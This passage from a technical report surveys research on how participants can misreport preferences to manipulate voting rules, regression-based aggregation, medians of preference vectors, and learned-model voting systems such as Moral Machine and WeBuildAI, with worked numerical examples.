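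The "hard" entries offer less protection than they seem to. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) had already shown that, under weak assumptions, uncertainty about the other votes can make manipulation hard even for a lone manipulator. But such results concern the worst case, and later work suggests that manipulations are often easy to find, which is why Conitzer and colleagues call complexity a weak barrier.

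The test in the last column is also weaker than it looks, because it rules out only lies that can never backfire. Even averaging passes it. If the other participants average exactly 0.35, honesty gives Ana a perfect result and any exaggeration spoils it, so no lie dominates honesty when she knows nothing about the others.

But she might still expect to gain from lying. Suppose she thinks the other two will report either 0.1 and 0.15, or 0.35 each. If she reports 0.8 instead of 0.35, the car's *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.35 in the first case and from 0.35 to 0.5 in the second, so the lie moves *r* 0.15 closer to what she wants in one case and 0.15 further away in the other. If she cares only about that distance, she can expect to gain whenever she thinks the first case is more likely. She only needs to know that other people probably care less about age than she does, not what they will answer.

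### Teaching neural networks to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured this kind of average gain. They trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, each to act as one strategic voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They tested eight voting methods.

Each network received the strategic voter's own valuation of every candidate, plus one of six kinds of information about the election:

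- each candidate's number of first places;
- the order of the candidates by first places;
- who would win if everyone voted honestly;
- which candidate beats which head to head;
- the size of each of those majorities;
- the order of those majorities by size.

The network then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers trained it on elections for which they had computed the best ballots, and tested it on thousands of new elections. Its score was the average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. A negative score means that honest voting would have been better on average. For comparison, they computed the gains of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

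Plurality and especially Borda were highly manipulable, even by networks given only which candidate beats which. Manipulating Borda also took smaller networks than manipulating some other methods. Black's method, which elects the candidate who beats every other head to head and uses Borda if there isn't one, shared some of Borda's weakness.

The most resistant methods overall were Minimax (the maximin rule in the table above) and Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle of majorities. Networks given only the winners under honest voting had an average gain against these two methods that was negative or barely positive. Instant runoff was also quite resistant to networks with limited information, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some other methods. Networks given only the honest winners still achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's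 gain under instant runoff.

The results also depended on how the researchers generated the voters. When they drew each voter's valuations independently at random, large enough networks learned to profit under all eight methods when given only who beats whom. When they placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map and had voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profit against Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. Nanson's method repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, and manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. The networks still learned to manipulate it with random valuations and six or fewer candidates.

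More detailed information often helped less than expected. With six candidates, knowing first-place totals helped little except under plurality, and knowing the size of the majorities helped much only under Borda and Black's method. With more candidates, the ideal manipulator could gain more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

### From one election to many unseen cases

The networks had two advantages over a participant who trains a proxy. They received information about each election they voted in, and they could choose a new ballot each time.

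Without these advantages, a voter would find it harder to carry out a manipulation like the one against Borda, because she has to know which rival to bury. Suppose a food charity's proxies use Borda to choose who receives each donation. A volunteer who puts poverty first, and expects the others to favour nearby recipients, could answer as if being nearby counted against a recipient. Her proxy would then rank nearby recipients lower in every case. That might help a poorer recipient further away, but it would also hurt a very poor one who lives nearby. To know whether the lie helps her overall, she would need to know roughly how often each kind of case will occur.

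Not knowing how others will vote does much less to prevent misreporting when reports are averaged than it does in Holliday and colleagues' elections. Those elections use independent random valuations, so no candidate is a favourite before the votes come in, and a voter without information about the particular election has nothing to exploit. Real participants often know how their views differ from most people's, and they can use that knowledge in every future case. If Ana is right that the others care less about age, exaggerating how much she cares can only help her, as long as it doesn't push the average past her true view.

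Group size limits what Ana can achieve. Holliday and colleagues note that a single voter can almost never change the result of an election with thousands of voters. An average responds to every report, but with 100 participants Ana would have to overstate *r* by 15 to raise the average by 0.15. The questionnaire may not allow an overstatement that large. If its most extreme question is a choice between five people and one person a decade younger, her answers cannot distinguish an *r* of 5 from an *r* of 50. If the system therefore records no value above 4, her overstatement would raise the average by less than 0.04.

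## 2010 to 2021: medians and absolute-error fitting as protection

When each participant reports a single number, taking the median removes the reward for exaggeration that averaging creates. But a preference vector contains several numbers, and some systems never compute a separate vector for each participant. From 2010 onwards, researchers worked out how much of the median's protection remains in these harder cases.

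### Fitting one model to everybody's answers

A system can pool all the answers and fit a single model to them. Fitting and aggregation then become the same step, and whether a person can gain by lying depends on the fitting method.

In *Incentive compatible regression learning*, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) studied this problem for regression, or fitting a formula that predicts a number. One of their examples is the clothing chain Zara, which predicts each shop's stock needs partly from its manager's requests. Popular items are scarce, so many managers ask for more than they need.

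Suppose three shops of size 1, 2 and 3 need 10, 22 and 16 coats. The company fits a straight line to the managers' requests and sends each shop the number the line predicts for its size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats the shop needs | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Least squares, honest requests | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Least squares, middle shop requests 40 | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| Least absolute error, either way | 10 | 13 | 16 |

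Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Under this method, the middle manager gets 16 coats if he is honest and exactly the 22 he needs if he asks for 40. Least absolute error picks the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors, and it gives him 13 coats whatever he asks for.

Under least squares, a request twice as far from the line pulls on it twice as hard. Under least absolute error, every request pulls equally hard, and only the side of the line it is on matters. The middle manager's honest request is already above the line, so asking for more does not move the line under least absolute error.

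He could change his pull by requesting fewer coats than the line predicts for him, but this can't raise his prediction. Suppose it did. The higher line fits his false, low request worse by the full amount of the rise, so it must fit the other shops better by at least that much. His honest request is above the old line, so the higher line fits it either better than the old line does or worse by less than the full rise. The company would therefore have chosen the higher line over the old one when he was honest.

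Dekel and colleagues proved that least absolute error is also group-strategyproof. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, restate the theorem in a strict form, which rules out even a coalition in which one member gains and nobody loses. It needs four conditions:

- Participants can lie about their answers but not about the features, such as the size of a shop.
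- Each participant gives one answer, cares only about the model's prediction for that one case, and wants it as close as possible to the truth.
- The set of allowed models is convex, meaning that a blend of two allowed models is also allowed. Linear models satisfy this.
- If several models fit equally well, a fixed rule chooses between them by minimising a strictly convex function, such as the sum of the squared weights.

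Chen and colleagues showed that the guarantee also holds when the designer gives participants different fixed weights or adds a convex penalty that keeps the model simple. Other changes that look just as harmless break it. For example, if the method weights errors in one direction at 0.4 and errors in the other at 0.6, a participant can sometimes gain by lying. Chen and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier proof about a different family of line-fitting rules, gave counterexamples, and proved the result under stricter conditions.

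A designer can also pay participants to report honestly. In *Truthful Linear Regression*, Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2018) propose paying each participant according to how well their answer helps predict the others' answers. They assume, though, that participants worry about privacy and don't care what the model predicts.

The second condition is the hard one to meet for systems that make decisions on people's behalf, because a participant typically answers dozens of questions and cares about every decision the model will make. Suppose three participants each say what the penalty per decade of age, *r*, should be for three kinds of accident, and the system fits a single *r* to all nine answers by least absolute error. Ana and another participant think *r* should be 0.4 for the first two kinds and 0 for the third, while the last participant answers 0 for all three. Five of the nine answers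 are 0, so the fitted *r* is 0, which Ana considers too low by 0.4 for the first two kinds. If she falsely answers 0.4 for the third kind as well, the fitted *r* becomes 0.4, which she considers right for the first two kinds and wrong only for the third.

### What strategyproof fitting costs in accuracy

Least absolute error ignores how far away an answer is, which is useful information when participants are honest. Suppose 51 of 101 participants want a value of 0 and 50 want 1. The median is 0, with a total squared error of 50. The mean is just under 0.5, with a total squared error of about 25. In larger groups split this way, the ratio between the two errors approaches 2.

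Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee a ratio below 2, so any method that always stays closer than that to least squares can be manipulated. But the best known guarantee for a strategyproof method was weak, allowing a ratio as large as the number of participants. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, showing that the best possible ratio is *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of coefficients in the model.

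Their method is least absolute error, with each participant's error weighted by the square root of their leverage. Leverage is how far the least-squares prediction for a participant moves when their answer rises by 1. The middle manager's leverage is 1/3, which is why he had to add 18 coats to his request to get 6 more. The other two shops each have a leverage of 5/6. Leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, which is two here because the line has a slope and a starting height. Leverage depends only on the public features, so nobody can influence the weights, and Chen and colleagues' theorem applies.

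The proof of the accuracy guarantee is short. Let $r^*$ be the list of errors under least squares, $\hat r$ the list under the new method, $W$ the weighted sum of absolute errors, and $D$ the distance between the two methods' predictions. Then

$$D \le W(\hat r) \le W(r^*) \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert r^*\rVert$$

The first inequality holds because an error of 1 in participant *i*'s prediction can account for a distance of at most the square root of *i*'s leverage. The second holds because the new method picks the model with the smallest $W$. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the leverages add up to *d*. By Pythagoras, the squared error of the new method is $\lVert r^*\rVert^2 + D^2$, which is at most *d* + 1 times the least-squares error.

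For the three shops, the squared error is 81 under the new method and 54 under least squares. The ratio is 1.5, below the guaranteed maximum of 3. With ten coefficients, that maximum would be 11. Huang and colleagues also proved that no strategyproof method has a better guarantee, and that choosing randomly among several of them doesn't help. According to the paper's statement on AI use, they proposed the weights and a GPT model derived the *d* + 1 bound.

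Chance does help under a weaker standard, which asks only that lying never improve a participant's result on average. Huang and colleagues' randomised method works like this:

1. Draw about half as many participants as the model has coefficients. The probabilities depend only on public features and favour groups whose features differ from each other.
2. Force the model to match the drawn participants' answers exactly.
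3. Use whatever freedom is left to fit everyone's answers by least squares.

If someone who lies is drawn, they receive their false answer as their prediction. If they aren't drawn, they may gain a little from the least-squares step. The probabilities make the possible loss at least as large as the possible gain.

With one coefficient, the method returns the average half the time and a randomly drawn answer the other half. In Ana's first example, she wants an *r* of 0.35 and the others report 0.1 and 0.15. If she reports 0.8 instead of 0.35, the average moves from 0.2 to 0.35, which is 0.15 closer to what she wants, but the method uses the average only half the time. One time in six, it draws her own report and the car uses 0.8, which is 0.45 too high. Half of 0.15 and a sixth of 0.45 are both 0.075, so on average she gains nothing.

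This method guarantees a squared error of at most

$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil + 1}$$

times the minimum, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 1.5 for one coefficient and about 1.83 for ten, and Huang and colleagues proved that it is the best possible.

The balance depends on how much participants mind errors of different sizes. The calculation assumed that an error twice as large is twice as bad for Ana. This is reasonable for the car if the cases' tipping values are evenly spread, because the number of decisions that go against her is then proportional to the error. If the harm to her instead grows with the square of the error, a small exaggeration helps her, because being slightly wrong when the method draws her does almost no harm. Her best report is then about 0.46. Huang and colleagues showed that no randomised method can guarantee better than *d* + 1 for such participants.

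### Tradeoffs that have to agree with each other

If each participant has a separate vector, the obvious way to extend the median is to take it one number at a time. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) proposed letting people vote on questions such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline. They preferred the median to the average, but with three activities to compare, medians taken this way may be inconsistent with each other.

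| | Gallons as bad as clearing an acre of forest | Bags as bad as a gallon | Bags as bad as clearing an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Every voter's numbers are consistent, since the first two multiply to give the third. The medians are not, because 200 times 2 is 400.

The designer can avoid this by asking for only two of the tradeoffs and calculating the third, but then the outcome depends on which two the designer picks. An acre is worth 400 bags if the designer leaves out the last column and 300 if it stays. The outcome also depends on whether the designer breaks activities into parts. In another of the paper's examples, a gallon of gasoline contributes one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence. Two voters think a gallon is as bad as three bags. One counts global warming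 as two bags and energy dependence as one, and the other does the reverse. A third voter counts each as one bag. The median is one bag for each part, so a gallon comes to two bags. If the designer had asked about gasoline directly, the median would have been three.

In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) looked for consistent tradeoffs that stay as close as possible to the votes. The simplest rule adds up the absolute differences between the chosen tradeoffs and everybody's votes, and picks the consistent set with the smallest total. In the example this gives 200, 1.5 and 300. The rule changes the gallon-to-bags tradeoff because that column has the smallest numbers, so disagreement there adds little to the total. But if the voters measure forest in small enough units, the forest columns have the smallest numbers and the same rule sets a gallon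 at two bags, so the gallon-to-bags tradeoff depends on the unit used for forest area.

Measuring the differences between logarithms removes this problem. Under some additional conditions, the paper shows that the logarithmic rule is the only rule of this type that gives the same result in any units. The rule can produce ties. In the example, three changes tie: lowering the first median to 150, lowering the second to 1.5 and raising the third to 400. Each changes one median by a factor of 4/3.

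The paper leaves open whether voters can gain by misreporting under these rules, but the regression results give part of the answer. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithmic rule in effect gives each activity a score and fits the differences between scores to the votes by least absolute error. If each voter judged one pair of activities and cared about no other, the rule would be group-strategyproof by Dekel and colleagues' theorem. Voters who judge every pair are in the same position as Ana with her three kinds of accident.

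A decade later, *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gave a more general answer, considering groups that judge several connected quantities. In one example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but the first two imply a GDP of 2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since the first two imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

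They proved that this conflict is unavoidable once three or more issues constrain each other. If a rule accepts any consistent judgements, always returns consistent ones, treats people equally, and is neutral between two sets of judgements when the group splits into two camps, then somebody can sometimes manipulate it. A rule is safe from manipulation only if it settles each issue using only the judgements on that issue, since otherwise a person could shift the result on one issue by lying about another. But a rule that settles issues separately can't ensure that the results are consistent.

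With an odd number of voters and a fair way to break ties, the logarithmic rule meets all of these requirements, so voters can sometimes manipulate it. But the definition of manipulation includes any lie that moves the result on one issue toward the liar's own view, even if the results on other issues move further away. A voter who cares about all the tradeoffs might therefore not want to tell such a lie.

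Preference vectors avoid the inconsistency if the weights can take any values, because any combination of medians is then a valid vector. Some constraints, such as requiring the weights to add up to 1, bring the problem back.

### Two kinds of median for whole vectors

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors. The two are the same when there is only one weight but can be very different when there are several. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three people who report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

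The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three people give each feature a weight of zero. If these were preference vectors for the car, every option would score 0 and the car would have no basis for choosing. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives some weight to what each person cares about.

The coordinate-wise median is still the safer of the two against a single liar. Suppose participants want the result to be as close as possible to their own vector. As with a single number, misreporting a weight cannot bring its median closer to the participant's real value, and it does not affect the other weights. No combination of lies can therefore bring the result closer.

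A coalition can do better by misreporting together. If the three people in the example all report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that point becomes the coordinate-wise median, and each of them is about 0.82 away from the result instead of 1.

For vectors with two weights, there are few alternatives to the coordinate-wise median. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) draws on earlier proofs about where to put a building when everybody wants it nearby. With an odd number of people, only coordinate-wise medians are strategyproof, treat everyone equally and never choose a place when another would be better for some people and worse for nobody. The designer can still choose the direction of the axes.

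Goel and Hann-Caruthers also calculated how far total travel distance under the coordinate-wise median can exceed the minimum. If three people live at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the rule puts the building at (0, 0), and they travel 5 units in total. The minimum is about 4.47, reached at the geometric median, (0, 1). The ratio of 1.12 is the worst possible for three people, and in larger groups it can approach 1.41. No other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people equally has a better worst case.

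The geometric median works like a tug-of-war in which everyone pulls the result toward their own vector with the same force, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out. Reporting a more distant vector doesn't make anyone pull harder, so a coalition needs at least half of the participants to move the result wherever it likes, while under averaging one person can do this alone.

But participants can change the direction they pull in. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain by dividing a participant's distance from the result when they are honest by their distance when they lie. In a simple case with three participants, the ratio comes close to 1.15. They prove that the ratio has no upper limit in general, so the geometric median isn't even approximately strategyproof in this sense.

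The large gains occur when the other participants are polarised. Suppose they disagree strongly about age but agree almost completely about health. A pull along the age axis moves the result a long way, while a pull along the health axis barely moves it. If Ana wants to change both, an honest report wastes some of her pull on health. She does better to report the same weight on health as everyone else and put all her pull into age. If everybody does this, the reported vectors become more polarised and the incentive to misreport grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a "vicious cycle" in which voters end up ignoring everything except the most divisive issue.

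They also have a more reassuring result for large groups. Suppose the vectors have at least five weights and the other participants' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution. With enough participants, there is almost certainly a limit on what any of them can gain, and it depends on how lopsided the distribution is. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio between how strongly the others' pulls resist movement in the stiffest direction and in the loosest one. The limit on the gain is then a factor somewhere between

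$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda$$

If all directions resist equally, $\Lambda$ is 1 and nobody gains. If $\Lambda$ is 4, the limit is between 1.25 and 4, and if it is 100, the limit is at least 5. The limit applies to the ratio between two distances, and in a large group both may be almost the same as the distance without the participant's vote. Large gains also require the participant's target to be in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to be rare in practice.

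In a simulation, the researchers drew 500,000 vectors with two weights and added 5,000 manipulators who all wanted the same result. The manipulators gained more as the distribution became more lopsided. The researchers picked the target because it was vulnerable, so the simulation shows how the gain grows but not how often people could achieve it.

A possible remedy is to stretch the space before taking the geometric median and undo it afterwards, which weakens pulls along the polarised directions. With the right stretch, the rule becomes strategyproof in the limit of many participants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether such a stretch always exists and how to find it. The right stretch also depends on which features a participant cares about most, so one stretch may not suit everyone.

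### When only the direction of a vector matters

All these results about medians of vectors assume that participants want the result to be close to their own vector. But with a linear score, only the direction of the result affects decisions, not its length. The next two examples, constructed for this report, show that the coordinate-wise median does not prevent manipulation in this case.

Three participants have the true vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 2). If they report honestly, the medians are 2 and 1, so the result is (2, 1). Now the first participant reports (4, 0).

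| First participant reports | Result | Distance from (2, 0) | Angle from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 26.6° |
| (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 1.41 | 18.4° |

The result is now further from the participant's vector but points in a more similar direction. If cases are spread evenly, the system decides about 90 per cent of them as the participant would, up from 85 per cent.

The median theorem does not apply here because it assumes single-peaked preferences, with a favourite value for each weight. This participant ignores the second feature, but the others have fixed its weight at 1. Raising the first weight makes the second matter less, so the participant always wants the first weight to be larger and has no favourite value for it, not even the 2 in their true vector.

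The false report also doesn't misstate any preference, since (2, 0) and (4, 0) have the same direction. If the system infers length from how consistently people answer pairwise comparisons, a participant could lengthen their vector by answering more consistently than usual.

With two features, the designer can prevent this by fixing the first weight at 1, as in Ana's car, if everyone gives that feature a positive weight. The second weights then become 0, 1 and 2/3. Their median is 2/3, and the first participant can't move it closer to 0.

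Scaling every vector to length 1 also works in this example, but it isn't enough with three features. Suppose the true vectors are (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), which all have length 1. The coordinate-wise median is (0.6, 0.6, 0), at an angle of 64.9° from the first participant's vector. If that participant reports (1, 0, 0), which also has length 1, the median becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the angle falls to 61.3°. The false report raises the median's first weight above the participant's true weight of 0.6, but it still helps them because the second feature, which they don't care about, counts for relatively less.

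## 2017 to 2019: the first systems in which learned models vote

Under the coordinate-wise median, a participant can sometimes gain by submitting a longer vector that points the same way. Length matters even more under averaging, and the first large system in which learned models voted averaged participants' vectors without fixing their length. Noothigattu and colleagues built it to decide what a car with failed brakes should do, following an earlier position paper's suggestion that models of people's moral values could vote.

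### The Moral Machine system

The answers came from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups the car should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The data set contains 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. Each group has 23 features: whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types (such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs), and the total number of characters.

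The system fits a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. This model gives every option a linear score, like Ana's, but adds a random amount to each score whenever the person makes a comparison. The person picks whichever option comes out higher. If β is the preference vector and *x* and *z* are the features of the two options, the chance of choosing *x* is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

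where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. A lead of 0 gives a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of 0.52 gives 70 per cent, and a lead of 1.64 gives 95 per cent. The fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the β that makes the person's actual answers most probable.

The system then averages all 1.3 million vectors into one, which defines a summary model. This model represents an imaginary electorate whose rankings vary randomly around the average scores. When the car meets a real case, a voting rule picks the winner from these rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues added the averaging step because a car has only a split second to decide, too little time to consult 1.3 million models.

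The summary model chose the same option as a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. The summary therefore reproduces the individual models well, but this does not show that those models represent their owners. In simulations with 20 features, models trained on 30 comparisons per person led to the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time. The website's visitors answered about half as many questions, which involved slightly more features.

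Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out when the system combines the models. That is plausible for careless answers, which err in all directions. But if one side exaggerates more than the other, averaging over more people doesn't remove the resulting bias.

### Why changing the voting rule cannot help

A designer who worries about manipulation might look for a better voting rule for the last step. Noothigattu and colleagues proved a theorem that rules this out, although they were interested in speed rather than incentives. It covers every rule with three properties:

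- It is anonymous, so it treats all voters alike.
- It is neutral, so it treats all options alike.
- It is monotonic, so moving a winner up on some ballots neither makes it lose nor turns a loser into a winner.

Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin all qualify. When any such rule is applied to the imaginary electorate's rankings, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first. An option's average utility is its score under the averaged vector.

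The proof starts from a fact about the bell curves. If A has a higher average score than B, then any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Suppose that 12 per cent of the imaginary voters rank A, C, B and 8 per cent rank B, C, A, and that the rule elects B but not A. If the surplus 4 per cent who rank A, C, B move B up to just below A, B still wins and A still loses, because the rule is monotonic. If they then move A down to where B was, their ranking becomes B, C, A, and A still loses. Repeating this for every such pair of rankings produces the original electorate with A and B exchanged. A neutral rule that elected B before must now elect A, which is a contradiction.

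Replacing Borda with Copeland could therefore change the car's choices only when there are ties. Kahng and colleagues, who include two of the system's designers, call the choice of rule "a nonissue" in this system. The choice doesn't affect incentives either, because participants influence the outcome only through the average. If exaggeration moves the average in a participant's favour, no rule covered by the theorem can undo that.

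Random dictatorship doesn't prevent misreporting at this stage either. It is strategyproof when it draws a real participant, but here it would draw an imaginary voter whose ranking depends on the averaged vector. A participant who shifts the average therefore also shifts the alternatives' odds of winning.

Averaging the models also removes the protection against misreporting that majority voting offers when there are only two options, as in every Moral Machine dilemma. If the car had time to let the individual models vote, that protection would remain, as long as each model copied its owner perfectly.

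### How to exaggerate with yes-or-no answers

Visitors to the website can lengthen their vectors by answering more consistently than they honestly would, which can give them more influence.

Suppose Cleo answers 20 questions that all present the same choice, between saving a number of passengers and saving the same number of otherwise identical pedestrians. She leans towards saving the pedestrians and honestly picks them 14 times. Maximum likelihood gives her a weight of 0.52, the value at which Φ equals 14/20. If she instead picks them 19 times, her weight rises to 1.64. Nine other participants lean slightly the other way, with weights of −0.1, so each has a 46 per cent chance of picking the pedestrians.

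| Cleo picks the pedestrians | Her weight | Average of the ten weights | Average chance of picking the pedestrians | Proxies that favour the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 times out of 20 | 0.52 | −0.04 | 48.4% | 1 of 10 |
| 19 times out of 20 | 1.64 | +0.07 | 50.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 20 times out of 20 | no finite value | no finite value | 51.4% | 1 of 10 |

When Cleo is honest, the average is negative and the car saves the passengers. When she picks the pedestrians 19 times, the average becomes positive and the car saves the pedestrians, although nine of the ten participants lean the other way. Picking them 17 times would be enough. She doesn't need to understand the statistics, since "always pick the pedestrians" is an easy rule.

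People can gain influence this way unintentionally. A person who decides by a fixed principle answers more consistently than one who considers each case separately, and so gets a longer vector and more weight in the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues had wanted the summary to match the average of the individual models' rankings, which would give "equal importance to each voter". They found no straightforward way to compute one, so they averaged the utilities instead. The table's fourth column applies their first aim to this example. Cleo could never count for more than one full vote, but she would still gain by exaggerating, which would raise her chance of picking the pedestrians from 70 to 95 per cent. In the last column, each proxy casts a whole vote for the option it favours. Cleo's proxy votes for the pedestrians whether she picks them 14 times or 20, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

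If Cleo picks the pedestrians all 20 times, the probability of her answers is Φ(*w*)²⁰, where *w* is her weight. This probability keeps rising as *w* grows, so no value of *w* maximizes it. Her weight therefore depends on where the computer program stops searching, and could be large enough to outweigh everybody else.

The same formula is also a problem for honest visitors to the website. They answered about 14 questions, but the model has 22 independent features, since the total number of characters is the sum of the others. If none of the 14 contrasts is a linear combination of the rest, some vector agrees with all 14 answers, and lengthening it always makes those answers more probable. Many visitors would then have no finite best vector. Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and mention no limit on the vector's length, so it is unclear what determined each person's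 weight in the average.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, makes every estimate finite. With a penalty of half the squared weight, Cleo's weight is 0.48 for 14 answers, 1.38 for 19 and 1.76 for 20. She can no longer outweigh an unlimited number of people, but she can still change the result in the example. A stronger penalty reduces what she can gain, but it also pulls the weights learned from honest answers towards zero. Noothigattu and colleagues mention later work that assumes everyone's vector comes from a common distribution. That assumption improved predictions on the Moral Machine data, and it should also pull extreme vectors towards the rest.

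Normalisation scales each vector to length 1. With a single contrast, every weight becomes 1 or −1, so averaging gives the same result as a majority vote and Cleo loses by nine to one. With two contrasts, she can still increase her weight on one by reducing her weight on the other. Suppose 14 of her 20 honest answers on each contrast go one way. Her vector is (0.52, 0.52), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after scaling. If she instead gives 19 answers one way on the first contrast and splits her answers evenly on the second, her vector is (1.64, 0), which becomes (1, 0). Her weight on the first contrast rises by about 40 per cent, but she loses all influence over the second.

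### Letting each model vote on food donations

A system with few participants and more time can skip the averaging. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built one for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its employees chose the recipients by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipients were getting 70 per cent of the donations. The organisation wanted to reduce its employees' workload and send more food to those in greatest need, but reaching them could mean longer drives for its volunteers.

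The researchers recruited 23 participants: three employees, six donors, eight people from recipient organisations and six volunteers, one of whom took part with their partner. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given features such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last donation. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

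Fifteen participants completed all the sessions. After seeing where the model learned from their answers disagreed with their own rule, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their rule. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched their owners' answers between 56 and 94 per cent of the time.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The system adds up the Borda points and shows the top twelve to an employee, who makes the final choice. Borda uses only the order of the options, so the length of a preference vector has no effect, even though the researchers set no upper limit on the scores in participants' own rules. A participant can influence the result only by changing the order in which their model ranks the recipients.

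Some participants could influence the vote much more than others. In *WeBuildAI*, the participants themselves set the groups' shares of the vote, which averaged 46 per cent for employees, 24 for recipients, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15 of every 100 votes, while each of the six donors would have fewer than two if all their models voted. A false ranking from an employee would then move over eight times as many points as the same ranking from a donor.

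Recipients had the clearest reason to misreport. One food pantry in the study served 500 people a month in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate of 5 per cent, while another served 200 where the rate was 53 per cent. The first would receive more food if the models favoured large organisations, and the second if they favoured poor areas. The questions didn't name the organisations, but people who worked at one could tell which features favoured their own.

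Participants also received some of the information they would need to manipulate the vote. Five attended an early workshop where the researchers explained the Borda count and showed them other people's models and the average model of each group. They may have been able to revise their own models afterwards. The information also helped participants understand and judge the system, so withholding it to prevent manipulation would have made that harder.

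Nothing in the results suggests that anyone took advantage of this. All but one of the participants who chose between two models cared most about how closely each represented their beliefs. They also explained their first answers aloud to a researcher, which would make a lie harder to keep up. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these participants as "exceptionally thoughtful", although careful people are also better at working out which false answers would help them.

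Strategic answers would be hard to spot in the data, because people also change their answers for honest reasons. One volunteer at first sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. While writing her own rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and she tried to answer new questions accordingly. The data could look exactly the same if she had changed her answers to influence the vote.

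### Borda, prediction errors and false rankings

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and robust to errors in the predicted rankings. The point about robustness comes from Kahng and colleagues, who asked which voting rules give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

Kahng and colleagues assume that each proxy's ranking is a random distortion of its owner's true ranking, following the Mallows model. Each pair of options that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by a constant φ between 0 and 1. A Borda score adds up an option's positions in all the rankings, so a few places gained in one ranking can offset a few lost in another. They proved that if one option leads another by enough Borda points per voter, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of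 voters grows.

In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, errors never reversed the order of two options when the noise parameter φ was 0.3 or less. At higher noise, reversals happened mainly between options with similar scores.

Kahng and colleagues proved that errors in the predicted votes can reverse the results of pairwise-majority-consistent rules, even when the majorities are large and there are many voters. These rules, which include Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs, must return a ranking in which every option beats all those below it head to head, if one exists.

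A small example adapted from their proof shows how. Suppose 53 per cent of voters rank the options A, B, C and 47 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C head to head, so it wins under any of these rules. Now suppose the proxies put neighbouring options in the right order 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of the first group's proxies then swap A and B, but only about 2 per cent of the second group's do, because A and B are at opposite ends of that group's ranking. The expected share of proxies that prefer A to B falls from 53 to 48.7 per cent, so with thousands of voters B almost always wins.

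| Rankings | Borda points per voter: A | B | C | Borda winner | Head-to-head winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
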